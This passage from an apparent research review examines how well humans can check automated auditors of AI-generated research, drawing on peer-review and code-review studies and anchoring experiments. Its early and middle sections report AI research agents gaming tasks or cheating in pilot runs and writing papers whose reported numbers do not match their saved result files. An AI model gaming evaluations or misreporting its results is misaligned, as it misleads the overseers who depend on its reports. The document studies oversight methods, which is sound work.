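The first result does test detection, because the researchers already knew that these runs involved gaming. But it covers only five runs, each audited three times. The auditor's instructions also list four patterns of cheating that match the ones from the pilot, so the same runs were used both to write the list and to test the auditor. Zhong and colleagues claim only that the auditors reliably detect "salient" gaming, which seems fair.

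The second result is weaker evidence. The researchers inspected finished audit reports, and they describe no step in which they judged the runs without them. Someone reading a clean report on a run of up to 12 hours has very little to disagree with. If all 15 runs were sound, an auditor that cleared every run without reading it would also have achieved perfect agreement.

The five known cases show that the auditors could catch fairly obvious problems, but not whether they would catch subtler ones. Zhong and colleagues say they cannot rule out behaviour such as an agent interpreting its task in a self-serving way.

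Three auditors also re-examined 40 of the main runs and reported no misconduct in any of their 120 verdicts. This is good evidence that these auditors rarely flag misconduct falsely, at least on runs where the agent never had the test data. The result is much weaker evidence that they catch every problem, because different models can overlook the same one, as Song found with planted errors.

### When humans disagreed with the auditor

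*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes an automated auditor that examined claims made by four AI research systems and the evidence behind them. It labelled the link between claim and evidence "supported" if the records confirmed it, "drifted" if they showed a mismatch, and "unverifiable" if they didn't settle the question. Human reviewers then checked 20 selected records and kept 14 of the auditor's labels.

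| Auditor's label | Records reviewed | Label kept | Changed to "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | 5 | – |
| Drifted | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Most of the changes happened because the reviewers could look for files that the auditor had not received. In one case, a claim compared two ways of representing time in a model, but the auditor couldn't confirm which code had produced each result. A reviewer found the records of both runs and matched their code fingerprints. Counting this as an auditor error would be misleading, because the auditor was right that its own evidence was insufficient.

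The changed "drifted" label concerned a sentence that could reasonably be read two ways. The sentence cited several forecasting papers as motivation for a design. The auditor read it as crediting those papers with a feature that the notes had listed as future work, while the reviewer read it as a general acknowledgement.

The 70% agreement therefore doesn't mean that the auditor was wrong 30% of the time. It also depends on which records the team selected. Half of the 20 were labelled unverifiable, compared with 198 of the 706 records in the main audit. If reviewers kept each kind of label at the same rate across all 706 records as they did in the 20, overall agreement would be about 85%. This estimate is also unreliable, because the team didn't draw the 20 at random, but it shows how much the selection alone can change the result.

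The published description mentions no blinding, but the reviewers clearly didn't accept everything they were shown. Their access to more files probably helped, because a person who can consult only the auditor's evidence will struggle to do more than repeat the auditor's reasoning. The team also had a model with web access re-examine all 198 unverifiable records. It found support for 135 of them and a mismatch in 35, so extra evidence can also uncover problems.

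Agreement on a label also does not show whether the problem matters. Two of the records each count as one agreement out of 14. In one, the auditor and the reviewer both objected to a claim that errors had fallen by 1.06–1.75%, because the recalculated range was 1.05–1.76%. In the other, both found that a claim reported an experimental setting as harmful on two tasks where it had helped.

### Humans who read everything together

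In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 117 computer-science papers that three commercial coding agents produced on the researchers' platform, ResearchArena. One machine reviewer read only the manuscripts. The three agents also reviewed each paper with access to its code and results. Two of the authors then assessed each paper together, with access to the manuscript, the files and all the machine reviews.

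The checks focused on facts verifiable from the files, such as whether a reported number appears in the saved results. In 5% of the papers by Codex, OpenAI's agent, results or settings in the text did not match the files. The figure was 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code, an agent from Moonshot AI. Across all three agents, about 44 of the 117 papers had such a mismatch.

Because the humans read every paper, they could catch problems that the machine reviewers had missed, even in papers those reviewers had rated well. But the published rates combine any problems the humans found themselves with those a machine reviewer had pointed out. If the reviews drew the humans' attention to some numbers and away from others, the true rates could be higher. The two authors also judged each paper together, so their verdicts can't show whether two people would have agreed independently.

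Still, the gap between 5% and 77% is probably too large to come from uneven attention. Reviewers who open the results file can see whether a number matches it, so they have little reason to defer to the audit. The humans also disagreed with the machine reviewers on some points. For example, the machine reviewers gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, but Zhang and colleagues thought human reviewers would not count this as a strength.

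The same paper includes a comparison with independent human judgements. Zhang and colleagues ran the manuscript-only reviewer on 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference whose human reviewers had already scored them. The human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the machine scored them only 0.25 points higher. The team read the machine's reviews as favouring acceptance for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

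Some of the gap between human scores for accepted and rejected papers is automatic, because those scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Even so, a reviewer that favours half of the rejected papers is not much help in choosing between papers. Someone who read only the machine's reviews might have found each one sensible, and would have had difficulty seeing this weakness.

### Agreement is a mixture of accuracy and deference

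Suppose that a share *q* of an auditor's verdicts are right, and that people always agree with those. Suppose also that someone who has read a wrong verdict agrees with it with probability *b*. Then

agreement rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

The first term is the auditor's accuracy. The second is the errors the human missed, either because the report misled them or because they would have missed the problem anyway. A check that measures only the total can't separate the two terms, and if *b* is 1, agreement is perfect however bad the auditor is.

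An auditor that gets one verdict in five wrong would make three mistakes in 15 verdicts on average. The table shows how often people would still agree with all 15, assuming the verdicts are independent.

| Chance of agreeing with a wrong verdict (*b*) | Chance of agreeing with all 15 verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 74% |

A perfect score is therefore strong evidence for the auditor only if the humans were good at catching its mistakes; otherwise it is almost no evidence. For clean reports on defective projects, *b* is the share that people wrongly accept. The radiologists in Bernstein's study accepted a false "Normal" label in 21% to 33% of cases. The rough estimate from Tufano and colleagues' code reviews is much higher, since developers who started from GPT-4's review found only about 14% of the issues it had missed.

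Neither value applies directly to Zhong and colleagues, who know their own experiments far better than a typical reviewer would. They had prepared the tasks from published benchmarks and had already seen agents cheat in the pilot. Their *b* may well be low, but the check does not measure it.

### Confirming flags does not count misses

More commonly, people go through an auditor's flags and decide which are correct. This measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not the detection rate, because the defects the auditor missed are not among the flags.

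The largest project of this kind does not yet have its human judgements. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a talk from August 2026, Madeleine Udell of Stanford described 50 audits of papers from two optimization journals. The talk doesn't present these papers as AI-generated, so they fit the subject less closely than the other cases. The auditing is more thorough than most, though, because the AI agents rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, run the authors' code and compare the results.

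The audits produced 1,105 candidate findings, or about 22 per paper. One finding is that a paper claims its method is 2.5 times as fast as another, but the released timings show a factor of 1.32. Another is that every confidence interval is 41% too wide because the calculation divides by the wrong sample size. Both findings are easy to confirm. Udell plans to have authors and other experts judge the findings and does not yet claim a precision or detection rate.

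She cites a separate project in which experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings, or 83%. If her own experts eventually confirm the same share of the 1,105 findings, the audits will have found about 920 real problems. That would be 92% of the total if the 50 papers contain 1,000 real problems, but 31% if they contain 3,000. Even if the experts judged every finding correctly, they would not know how many problems the auditor missed.

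Measuring what share of defects an auditor finds requires a list of defects from a source other than the auditor. Udell mentions one such test, SciCoQA, which contains 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code. The best model found 46.7% of them. This test and the one with 83% precision involved different tools, so the two figures don't describe a single auditor. But one auditor could easily have both rates, and someone who saw only its confirmed flags would probably think it much more thorough than it was.

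Precision also depends on who judges the findings and on what the auditor reports. Authors know their code best but have a reason to play down its faults, while outside experts don't have that motive but may lack the background to refute a plausible finding. An auditor can improve its precision by reporting only the most obvious problems, so Udell proposes setting the reporting threshold in advance.

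The review in *Making AI Scientists Auditable* has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The main audit labelled 491 of its 706 records "supported", but only five of the 20 records in the human review had that label. Any mismatch the auditor missed would be among the supported records. All six of the reviewers' changes cleared a claim the auditor had doubted, but the reviewers had few chances to find a problem it had missed.

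### What a blind check of the same 15 runs would add

Zhong and colleagues' 15 cleared runs would be a good place to try a better method, a blind check. Reviewers would receive the task, logs and code for each run, but not the audit report. They would write down a verdict and any problems they found before seeing the auditor's conclusions. The graders in *RECLAIM* also worked blind.

If a blind reviewer found a problem in a run the auditor had cleared, a third person could go back to the files and decide which of them was right. The existing check is much less likely to turn up such cases. Suppose the auditor had missed gaming in three of the 15 runs. If people working blind find each instance half the time, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If people who start from a clean report find each instance only 14% of the time, as in the estimate from code review, their chance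 would be 36%.

Blinded reviewers might still expect every run to be clean, particularly if they know that the auditor has never flagged one. The researchers could mix in the five pilot runs that involved gaming, in random order and without telling reviewers how many there are. This would give reviewers a reason to look carefully and show how well they detect gaming. If a reviewer misses three of the five known cases, their judgment that the other 15 runs are clean isn't reliable.

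The main obstacle to checking these audits is the amount of work. An agent can run experiments for 12 hours, and reading the log of such a run from scratch might take a day or more, compared with a few minutes for the audit report. People who skim the log to save time would find fewer problems, so their agreement with the auditor would be weaker evidence that the audit is correct. Even careful readers can share the auditor's blind spots. And an auditor with a perfect score on 15 runs could still have a sizeable error rate.

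A blind check would show what people find without the report. To learn how the report changes those findings, researchers would need a second group to judge the same runs after reading it. The groups could not share members, because anyone who has already studied a run knows what is in it. Assigning people to the two groups at random would make this a small version of the controlled study that is missing.

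## What peer review and code review with AI have shown in daily use

Conferences and software companies already give people far more machine-written reviews than any research audit has produced. Their experience shows how people use these reviews under real deadlines, when the outcome matters. But nobody knows which of the papers or programs were defective, so the evidence consists mostly of surveys, scores and counts of comments. Conferences also usually give the machine reviewer only the manuscript, without the logs and code that an auditor of AI-generated research needs.

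### A machine review for every paper

In late 2025 AAAI, a major artificial-intelligence conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and could run Python code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews gave no scores or recommendations, and the conference kept all its human reviewers.

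To measure what the system caught, the team planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A second language model judged whether each review mentioned the planted error, and 64% did. Detection ranged from 76% for errors of correctness to 45% for errors about a paper's significance. The stage that checked significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, so some findings were left out of the final review. Someone who reads only that review can't tell which errors the system had found but omitted.

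The conference invited authors and committee members to answer a questionnaire about each review, human or machine, and received 5,834 responses. Of these, 1,434 came from committee members who were assessing an AI review:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
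| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

Half of these respondents noticed gaps in the AI review, which is encouraging, but they could report only the gaps they had seen. A defect that both the AI and the respondent missed gave the respondent no reason to agree with the first statement.

The respondents may also not be typical of reviewers. Each paper had at least two human reviewers in the first phase, so reviewers could have returned at least 45,954 questionnaires about AI reviews. They returned 1,305, or less than 3%. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to respond.

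### Why people cannot report their own anchoring

A person can report a changed evaluation only if they had formed one before reading the AI review. Whether the 13.8% shows that AI reviews rarely sway people therefore depends on when they read the reviews.

Biswas and colleagues do not say outright whether reviewers submitted their own reviews before seeing the AI ones, but the timing of the survey suggests that they did. Reviewers received the survey when the reviews became available to them, which was when the first-phase decisions came out for rejected papers and at the start of the authors' rebuttal for the rest. The senior committee members and area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, could read the AI reviews beside the human ones before the first-phase decisions, but they gave only 129 of the 1,434 survey responses.

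The 13.8% therefore mostly describes people who had probably already written a verdict, which gave them something to compare the AI review with and a reason to resist it. A scientist who reads an audit report before the research has no verdict of their own to compare it with, and so lacks that reason to resist it.

Reviewers also find it hard to notice their own anchoring. Suppose a reviewer would have given a paper a 6 on their own, but reads a long list of machine criticisms first and gives it a 5. The 5 feels like their own opinion, so they can sincerely say that the machine didn't affect their score. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false computer message were presumably also sincere when they later wrote that such a message would not be enough reason to do so.

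A point missing from a human review would show up only in a comparison with similar reviewers who had not seen the AI review. AAAI-26 had no such group, because every paper received an AI review.

A change of mind also does not show bias, because a reviewer who missed a real mistake in a proof ought to lower the score when the AI finds it. The 13.8% includes both justified and unjustified changes, and leaves out any that people did not notice.

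### Two rules for reviewers at ICML 2026

Unlike AAAI-26, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a randomised comparison, although it tested something different. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest points for the review.

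Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers switched 1,686 at random to the conservative policy and left the others under the permissive one.

| | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other, then compared their reviews on 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. Scores differed by 0.002 points, and reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer. Only the difference in length was statistically significant.

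These results leave open whether a model's findings would sway reviewers. The experiment tested the effect of letting reviewers use a model for reading and polishing. The conference gave them no audit report, and even the permissive policy forbade asking a model what was wrong with the paper. The experiment also had no list of known flaws, so it could not show whether either group missed more of them.

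Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the reviews ended, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It classified only 48.2% of the sampled reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative policy, and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy. Pangram makes mistakes, but the figures suggest that the policy affected whether reviewers used AI, though both groups included users and non-users.

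How much this weakens the experiment depends on how AI use is measured. By Pangram's count, the policy determined whether a review was human-written or AI-assisted in about 13 of every 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so the experiment could not have detected a half-point shift in those 13 reviews alone. The difference in use was much larger in the survey, where 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy and 91.5% under the permissive policy reported using AI. On those figures, the same interval would rule out an average shift of more than about 0.1 points in the affected reviews. But respondents most often used AI to polish text and understand papers, so even this tighter limit is not an estimate of how far a list of faults written by AI moves a score.

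Some reviewers used a model much like an auditor. Among respondents under the permissive policy, 40.7% had it check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited. One respondent admitted they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", though the survey can't show whether the model was right.

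The experiment also gives a rough check on self-reports. Of the reviewers who used a language model, 57.2% said it increased their confidence in their evaluations, and 76.2% said it improved their reviews. But reviewers recorded almost identical confidence under the two policies. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, area chairs rated the permissive-policy reviews only 0.08 points higher in the comparison of papers, and no higher in the comparison of reviewers.

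The surveyed users are not the same people as the randomised groups, and rule-breaking would hide part of any real effect. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on another survey result, that 83.7% of users had read and verified the model's output "very" or "extremely" carefully.

### Machine reviews that resemble one another

Reviewers who separately consult language models may receive much the same criticism. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 21% of which a classifier had labelled as fully AI-generated. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then measured how similar the lists were for reviews of different papers. A score of 1 would mean that two lists were identical.

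AI-generated reviews averaged 0.486, and all other reviews averaged 0.467. This gap of 0.29 standard deviations is small, but it was somewhat larger (0.35) in the weaknesses and questions sections, where reviewers make their criticisms.

Similarity between reviews of different papers measures how much a reviewer repeats stock remarks, not whether two reviewers find the same faults in one paper. A simulation in which AI agents reviewed 60 of the ICLR papers provides better evidence of that. Their reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the papers' original conference reviews, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. Stock remarks were also common. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

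The measure mixes style with substance, so two reviews can score as similar because they share a tone. However, the scores the AI agents gave support the same conclusion, since they correlated at 0.49 with one another but only at 0.15 with human scores.

Reviewers who start from machine-written reviews may end up writing similar reviews themselves. In code review, Tufano and colleagues found that developers who began with the same machine-written review tended to comment on the same lines. At a conference, three reviewers might each consult a model in private and raise the same objection, and an area chair unaware of the common source would naturally count that as three independent opinions.

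If the objection were mistaken, the apparent agreement among the three reviews would make it hard to dismiss. All three could also miss a defect that the models tend to overlook. An official, labelled AI review at least lets the chair see that a repeated point may have come from a single source.

How strongly people converge in practice is still unknown. In the ICLR data, Baumann and colleagues grouped AI-assisted human reviews with unassisted ones, so their comparison can't isolate reviewers who started from a machine's draft.

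### A review bot at a company

In software, developers usually submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues examine before the code joins the main project. *Automated Code Review In Practice* covers 4,335 pull requests at Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer. Of these, 1,568 came after the company introduced a review bot based on GPT-4. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request. Human reviewers left 0.31 before its arrival and 0.28 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. The three projects in the study changed in different ways:

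| Project | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Average time to close, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14, then 0.29 | 2 h 48 min, then 4 h 38 min |
| 2 | 0.37, then 0.08 | 6 h 6 min, then 3 h 7 min |
| 3 | 0.50, then 0.49 | 20 h 22 min, then 30 h 51 min |

In Project 2, human comments fell by almost four fifths, and the team closed pull requests in about half the time. This looks like what one of the 22 developers surveyed there had feared, that colleagues would assume the bot had already reported any other issues.

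There may also be a harmless explanation: people commented less because the bot had already raised the problems they used to raise. The study could not distinguish between the two explanations because it did not count the defects that reached the finished code in each period. In Project 1, by contrast, the number of human comments doubled. Since these are before-and-after comparisons, any change in the team or its work could also have affected the results.

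Developers marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved, meaning that they had implemented the suggestion. This figure measures acceptance rather than accuracy, since a developer who accepted a false flag and made a needless change to satisfy the bot would still be counted as a success.

### Developers who worry about relying on AI

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. About 46% of those who answered the question said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least that often. Developers reported helpful strategies for several other problems, such as imprecise or wordy comments, but none for overreliance.

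Worry doesn't measure overreliance, because a worried developer may reread the code, while a complacent one has no worry to report. People also liked the tools despite their worry, with 78% of respondents saying that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and only 4% saying that it had made them worse.

When AI comments appeared on code they were reviewing, 89% of respondents said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. This protects against false flags but not against defects the AI did not mention. Of those asked how they used AI for review, 79% said they used it to understand a change and guide their own review, so for many of them the AI influenced where they looked.

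### Too much trust or too much to read

Reviewers may read less closely because they rely on a machine or because they have more to read. Extra time or smaller submissions should help an overloaded reviewer, but may do little for one who believes the machine has already found everything.

Much of what developers told Newman and colleagues concerns the volume of code. Compared with before AI-assisted programming, 60% said they received overly large changes more often, while 13% said less often. Similarly, 47% said they more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said less often. AI-written code could cause both problems even without AI review.

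The largest set of repository data also fits an explanation based on volume. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the researchers examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their original rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for changes without it. (These figures leave out accounts that submit changes in bulk.)

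Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, to about 2.8 times its earlier level. If people had written as many comments as before, the number of comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of what it was. Most or all of the decline could therefore have happened without anyone commenting less.

This calculation is rough because it compares a median for contributors with a rate for all changes combined, and the people who write the code are not always the ones who review it. But two other details support it. The decline was nearly as steep among changes with no sign of AI use, although some of them probably had undetected AI help. The share of those changes that received at least one human review also stayed at about 80%. The data record whether AI helped write the code, but not whether a machine reviewed it, so they can't show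 how trust in an auditor affects attention.

Other repository studies disagree even about whether human review is increasing or decreasing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written pull requests. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get reviewed but each review is less thorough.

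A developer who asks an agent to write code and then approves it might count as an independent reviewer or as an author who approved their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice between these definitions alone determines whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code.

The effects of review volume and trust in AI are hard to separate in data from everyday work because one may lead to the other. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, and the interviews suggest that heavy workloads led some of them to adopt it. These developers might review superficially because they are busy, because they trust the tool, or both. A correlation between AI use and shallow review would look the same in each case.

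Experiments can hold the workload constant. In the flight simulator experiment, students with and without the computer aid had the same gauges to watch, but those with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce, so having more to watch can't explain the difference.

A conference could test for a similar difference in its own reviews by providing audit reports for a random half of its papers and keeping reviewers' workloads equal. If comments on unflagged problems fell only for papers with reports, the reports would be the likely cause. If they fell equally in both halves as submissions grew, recruiting more reviewers would help more than redesigning the reports.

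## When the reviewer sees the report, and what it shows

Reviewers may skim because they are busy or because they trust the language model. Either way, a journal or conference can easily change when reviewers see the audit report and what it contains.

Reviewers can read the report before the research, read the research before the report, or write down a verdict on the research before they receive the report.

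### Report first or research first

Reading the report first has advantages. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that, in earlier experiments, people decided faster and felt more confident when the AI's advice came first. A reviewer with one free hour can use the report to confirm three serious flags, and might have found none of them alone. The disadvantages are the anchoring and narrower search described in earlier sections.

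An AI summary influences people less when they read the source material first, at least on matters of opinion. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read customer reviews and an AI summary, then rated their attitude and their intention to buy. Their ratings followed the summary more closely when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. These ratings have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either order led to better judgments.

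A reviewer who reads the research first has at least started searching for problems before the report's flags direct their attention. But if they write nothing down, they can still lose a half-formed doubt when they open the report, and nobody will know they had it. The reviewer also decides how long to spend on the research first, and may study it for a day or glance at it for ten minutes.

### Recording a verdict before the report

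Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer, with an explanation, and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

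| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Delayed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

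The delayed designs removed less than half of the harm from wrong advice. They did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the delayed designs as significantly more complex. They also trusted and liked these designs less, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a conference that chose its procedure by surveying reviewers could choose a bad one.

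Delay barely changed overall accuracy, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The averages imply that success with right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, delay improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong at least about a fifth of the time. With a more accurate auditor, delay could do more harm than good, unless the errors it prevents are more serious than the ones it causes.

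A study of experts had a similar but weaker result. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence scores immediately, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers. The first group accepted 71% of the flags and the second accepted 65%.

For findings on which radiologists usually agree, the published error rates show separately what happened to true flags, false flags and findings the AI had missed:

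| | AI first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| True flags upheld | 89% | 92% |
| False flags upheld | 41% | 36% |
| AI-missed findings reported (*u*) | 73% | 75% |

None of these differences is reliable, because the standard errors run from 2 to 7 points and the AI missed only about 16 findings in the whole set. Still, there is no sign that deciding first helps reviewers search the unflagged part much better.

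Comparing findings near the AI's threshold gives better evidence of anchoring. The AI flagged every finding it scored at 0.6 or higher, so findings just above and just below 0.6 were almost alike except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's results first reported 20% of the findings just below 0.6 and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered before seeing the results reported 25% and 40%. The flag therefore had more influence when radiologists saw it first. The absence of a flag may also have discouraged them from reporting a finding (20% against 25%), though that gap is within the margin of error.

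Recording an answer first took no extra time; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists then hardly used the AI. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found in *From Tool to Teammate* that this reluctance can be a disadvantage when the AI is good. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a GPT-4 assistant's diagnostic suggestions either before or after giving their own answers. Scores averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the doctor first, which is not a significant difference, but scores on the final diagnosis and next steps were about 9% higher when doctors saw the AI first. The AI alone scored 87% and unaided doctors 75%, so following it usually helped. The researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so the trial provides little evidence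 about how well doctors resist it.

The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the assistant along with the case. The assistant was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on them anyway. A language-model auditor should therefore finish its report before it receives any of the reviewer's notes. Otherwise the two may agree because the model has anchored on those notes.

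### How much a late report can add

If reviewers record their findings first, the report can't reduce what they have already found. It can only add the defects that the auditor caught and they missed. Write *r* for the share of those extra flags that they accept. With *h*, *s* and *c* as before (*c* is the share of auditor-caught defects that the reviewer would find unaided), total detection is

*D* = *h* + *s*(1 − *c*)*r*

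The table compares this with reading the report first, for a reviewer who finds half of all defects unaided. When this reviewer reads the report first, they uphold 90% of true flags and find 10% of the defects the auditor missed.

| Auditor | Report first | Verdict first, *r* = 0.9 | Verdict first, *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (*s* = 0.4, *c* = 0.8) | 42% | 57% | 50% |
| Stronger (*s* = 0.72, *c* = 0.55) | 68% | 79% | 52% |

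With the weaker auditor, recording a verdict first is better even if the reviewer then ignores the report. With the stronger one, it is better only if the reviewer accepts more than about 55% of the extra flags. The value of 0.05 is the revision rate from the X-ray study. It is probably too low for audits, because only about half of that AI's flags were correct and a radiologist who disagreed with one had no line of code to check.

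The calculation also assumes that the reviewer has time for a full review before opening the report. Reading an X-ray takes three minutes, but reviewing the code and logs of an AI-generated study can take days. A practical compromise is for the reviewer to record a verdict on just the study's design before opening the report, such as whether the main comparison is fair and which control is missing.

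### Feedback on a review that already exists

People are more willing to revise when the machine comments on their own writing. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 ICLR 2025 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting. It flagged vague criticisms they should make specific, passages that might answer their questions, and unprofessional remarks.

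Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Updated reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though the sample included only reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions.

The feedback hardly affected the verdicts. Neither average score changes nor acceptance rates differed significantly between the groups. By design, the system suggested no new criticisms of the paper, so it could neither anchor reviewers on a false one nor alert them to a defect they had missed. The experiment shows that a late machine comment can improve how reviewers explain a judgement, but not that they would accept a contrary judgement.

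An auditor could use the same approach. If a reviewer has written that the data split looks sound, the auditor could ask which file they checked, without giving its own opinion of the split. That would prompt a second look while leaving the conclusion to the reviewer.

### Evidence without a verdict

A report's contents can matter as much as its timing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI that checks factual sentences by searching the web. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for paid human raters. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, and people did better.

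The researchers focused on those 280 sentences. They divided raters into ten groups. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, along with repeated warnings that it could mislead them.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
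| Judgement and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | No clear change | No clear change |

Selected quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. They raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The fuller outputs improved accuracy more when the AI was right, but reduced it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the gain.

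*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a related pattern on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers helped a lot when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. Splitting each question into smaller tasks, without showing the model's answers, avoided this imbalance. But when the model was right, people's accuracy was 25 points lower with the smaller tasks than when they saw its two answers.

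These results favour audit reports that put file names, quoted lines and recomputed numbers before the auditor's opinion of them. The argument is weaker for an auditor that is right 95% of the time, because people lose more by ignoring it. Evidence links also only help a reviewer check flags, not decide where to look in the unflagged part.

The benefit may also fade with practice. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again after they had gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and raters did significantly worse with the full output and a confidence score than with no help. Expert reviewers might therefore gain less from a report than the first results suggest.

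### Explanations and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whom Jain and colleagues cite, argue that people often overrely on AI by rational choice, accepting an answer when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

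The DeepMind results fit this view. A quotation with a link saves raters from searching for the evidence themselves, while a paragraph of reasoning gives them more claims to check and can persuade them that checking is unnecessary.

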